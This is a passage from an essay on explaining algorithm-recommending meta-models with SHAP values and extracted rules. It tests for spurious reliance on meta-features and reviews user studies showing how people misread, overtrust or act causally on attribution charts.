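If we computed interventional SHAP values for the meta-model of Tanaka and colleagues, some of the 23 meta-features would almost certainly rank high, because the model's output depends heavily on them. High-fidelity rules would probably test them too. Both explanations would describe the model accurately. An explanation that left these features out would be less accurate and would hide the problem.

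The best defense of attributions in causal work is that they can reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. Petelin recalls a well-known image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Explanation methods showed that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and few of the husky pictures. Test accuracy had not revealed this. But recognizing the mistake required knowing that snow is not part of the animal, and it is harder to judge whether a meta-feature such as the standard deviation of the column means is relevant.

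Attributions can therefore suggest possible causes, which researchers can then test. One way is to alter a dataset without changing what the algorithms do, as Tanaka and colleagues did. For ML2DAC, one could add 100 to every value in one column. This changes no distance between rows, so a changed recommendation would show that ML2DAC relies on something irrelevant to k-means and DBSCAN. Researchers could then add altered copies to the training data. When Tanaka and colleagues did this, R² averaged over several new kinds of stretching rose from 0.24 to 0.58, while R² on the original datasets fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

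To test whether a property affects which algorithm wins, researchers have to change it and run the algorithms. In the shop example, Camilo da Silva and colleagues suspected that kurtosis was a poor reason to recommend DBSCAN. One could make two copies of each of 100 datasets, add 5% outliers to one copy, run k-means and DBSCAN on both, and compare how well each algorithm recovers the original groups. If copying isn't possible, one can choose at random which datasets receive the outliers. Raskutti and colleagues show that a randomly assigned property is associated with the outcome only if it affects the outcome. Adding outliers would raise kurtosis but also shift the silhouette and the Hopkins statistic, so any effect could be attributed to the outliers but not to kurtosis alone.

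## What do people conclude from SHAP plots and rule lists?

Researchers have tested how people read these explanations in lending, medicine and employment services. The results are easy to misquote because the studies measured different outcomes. For the owner of the dataset in the three-tree example, an explanation could succeed in four ways:

- **Liking.** The owner finds the SHAP chart clear and useful.
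- **Trust.** The owner believes the meta-model and uses DBSCAN.
- **Prediction.** The owner can tell that the meta-model would recommend k-means if the Hopkins statistic were 0.5.
- **Better decisions.** The owner ends up with a better clustering than without the explanation.

One can happen without the others. A clear chart might lead the owner of the spiral data to trust the prediction of 0.975 and choose the useless k-means pipeline. Some studies also test whether people read the explanation correctly in the first place.

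### Data scientists who trusted the chart

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists census data, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP on a LightGBM model. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which, like the Explainable Boosting Machine, is a readable sum of curves. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

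Four of the 11 participants noticed the jump. One GAM user saw it and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two features held the same information, so users may also miss this in meta-models with dozens of near-duplicate features. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

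Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but found the explanation just as reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. Across both tools, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all.

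GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users did, but the two groups saw different models and chart designs, so the SHAP values themselves may not be the cause. Willingness to deploy a model is also an imperfect measure of trust in its explanation, because some participants reasonably relied on the model's performance figures.

People with more experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast among 23 data scientists. The novices used such tools out of curiosity, while the experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious.

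### Reading attributions as advice

There is direct evidence that people treat attributions as causes or instructions. In *EUCA* (2021), a participant saw that a health model gave body weight more importance than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell from the SHAP chart which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also used it to infer what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant should raise them.

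In the example of the three trees, the silhouette has a SHAP value of −0.375 for the recommendation when a dataset has a high Hopkins statistic and a high silhouette. Someone who followed that participant's reasoning to make the meta-model recommend DBSCAN would raise the silhouette further, but only lowering it can change the recommendation.

Xuan and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment on 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP charts. Each person answered ten questions, all of which included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". That option was correct for six questions, including one type that asked whether raising a particular feature would raise the score. People who saw only the SHAP chart answered 28.7% of these six questions correctly, compared with 67.6% of the other four. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on a question with the options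 "higher", "lower" and "cannot tell".

People make the same mistake with explanations other than SHAP. The other participants saw curves of how the score changes as one feature varies, which can be used to answer questions about changes. When a question couldn't be answered from the curves, participants who saw only the curves recognized this 16.4% of the time. In the interviews, all nine people had used the slope or shape of such curves to judge which feature mattered most to the current score.

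Researchers make related mistakes in published papers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some, but not all, of these conclusions were causal. For example, one paper used SHAP values to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

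### Liking and trust

Many studies of SHAP in practice measure only opinions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other clinicians strongly supported SHAP, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Many liked that the explanations matched their clinical experience. Such a match is a reason to feel comfortable with a model, but it can also occur when the model relies on a shortcut that happens to look medically sensible.

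Legal and other experts were less enthusiastic in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing or uninformative, and two thought the plots might mislead people.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules, and that those who used them more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). The paper notes that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study didn't test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

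Trust is useful only if people trust the right predictions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports ten clinicians' views on SHAP, a tree-based explanation and a readable probabilistic model, all used to predict whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Orlowska, in a thesis on the same project, reports that clinicians accepted the prediction in 86% of cases, although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Measuring how much the explanations contributed to this would require a comparison with clinicians who saw only the predictions.

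### Predicting what the model will do

In most experiments that compare attributions with rules, people try to predict a model's output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which people predicted correctly 70.7% of the time without an explanation, 75.8% with rules from a method called Anchors and 81.9% with feature weights from LIME. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the difference between rules and weights could be due to chance. In the 2022 paper, a program trained on the same task reached 94.2% with LIME after only 16 examples, so the weights contained much more information about the output than people used.

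*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 340 people. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines from six attributes. Each learned from a small surrogate decision tree, the weights of a linear surrogate, or a mixture of the two. Both surrogates matched the network on 90% of the cases shown, so anyone who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90%.

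When people could see the tree's rules, they predicted 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines correctly. When the rules were hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which suggests that the weights were easier to remember. Neither format was better overall. People did better with rules than with weights on mushrooms when the explanations were visible (78.7% against 65.6%), and better with weights on wine when they were hidden (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers think this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear.

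Participants also had to change one attribute to make the network change its answer. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the difference wasn't significant. The rules probably did worse on wine because the tree's thresholds differed from the network's. People who had learned a rule tended to make smaller changes, which may have crossed the tree's threshold without reaching the network's. A surrogate with 90% fidelity can therefore be a poor guide to what would change a recommendation, a problem that exact rules wouldn't have.

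These figures are probably optimistic, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test. The weights were also the same for every case, unlike SHAP values, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHAP or extracted rules would better help someone predict a meta-model's recommendations.

### Making better decisions

The most realistic test of how SHAP explanations affect decisions took place in an unemployment service. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave 156 counselors an XGBoost model's estimate of each client's risk of long-term unemployment. Counselors at three job centers saw only the estimate, while those at three others also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. Counselors could overrule the model, and the researchers later checked which clients had stayed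 unemployed.

Decisions were worse when the explanation included a feature whose apparent effect contradicted what the counselors already believed. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict drew attention away from other relevant information. The researchers randomized only six centers, not individual counselors, so other differences between the centers could have affected the results.

Similarly, a user of a meta-model who thinks kurtosis is irrelevant to density-based clustering might reject a good DBSCAN recommendation because kurtosis appears in the chart.

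Other experiments have found little benefit. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared attributions with a placebo explanation in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. The attributions helped people's decisions only marginally, and sometimes made them worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a 2019 evaluation that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

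According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), explanations sometimes reduce overreliance and improve decisions, but the findings on whether they help users are mixed.

### What reduced misreading, and what didn't

Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help. When Xuan and colleagues showed their nine interviewees three kinds of explanation side by side, people often kept relying on their favorite one and took any apparent agreement as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also failed to correct many misreadings, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

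The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does tell them, and tested two versions in the experiment. One only said what the chart couldn't show and why. The full version also provided an explanation that did answer the question. Participants practiced with the chatbot, then took the test without it. The results for SHAP charts were:

| Support during practice | Correct when the chart gives the answer | Correct when it doesn't |
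|---|---|---|
| Chart with a brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that states the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also answers the question | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People also did better on the questions the chart could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But those with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, and the test covered the kinds of mistakes the chatbot was designed to correct. Even with the full version, people missed a third of the questions the chart couldn't answer. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

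It did show that ratings can be misleading. People who learned only about the SHAP chart's limits understood the chart much better than people who saw it with just a note, but they rated it as less detailed. A designer who relied on those ratings might remove the information about the chart's limits. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that adding written explanations to SHAP plots made laypeople feel they understood more, but its ratings don't measure whether they did.

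The evidence on training is weaker. Kaur and colleagues gave participants a tutorial, and most still couldn't describe the charts. The nurses had an hour of training, but nobody tested their understanding afterward. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues tested whether showing the uncertainty of the attributions helps.

Ragodos and colleagues instead changed the numbers, dividing each SHAP value by *x* − *x̄*, the feature's value minus its average. In a linear model, a feature with slope *β* has a SHAP value of *β*(*x* − *x̄*), so the division recovers the slope, and the sign no longer depends on whether the feature is above or below average. The correction brought the explanations closer to the true relationships in the data but didn't fully solve the problem. For the three trees, it would give a slope for the silhouette, although the score changes only when the silhouette crosses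 0.

The order in which people see information may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on other kinds of explanation, in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view, so asking users to commit to a first guess may reduce this reliance.

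### How far this applies to choosing algorithms

No published experiment seems to have tested SHAP or extracted rules on people choosing an algorithm or using AutoML, software that builds machine learning pipelines automatically. The closest is *Trust in AutoML* (2020), in which 20 people with machine learning experience reviewed automatically built pipelines and rated their trust and understanding. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) interviewed 19 people about using AutoML at work.

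The results of Kaur and colleagues probably apply best to clustering recommenders, because their participants resemble the people who use these tools and the study used SHAP to explain the same kind of boosted trees. Meta-features may be even harder to judge than census data. Most data scientists would question a jump in income at age 38 if they thought about it, but few know what value to expect for the standard deviation of the interquartile ranges.

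The lending results apply less directly to meta-models, because loan applicants want to know what to change about themselves, while the owner of a dataset usually wants to choose an algorithm and leave the data alone. Someone could still make the same mistake by rescaling or dropping columns to move a meta-feature in the direction that looked favorable on a SHAP chart.

Medical studies of trust may overstate the danger here. A doctor usually can't try both treatments on the same patient, but the owner of a dataset can often run both k-means and DBSCAN in a few minutes and look at the clusters. That comparison protects only the people who make it, and many people use a recommender to avoid trying the alternatives.
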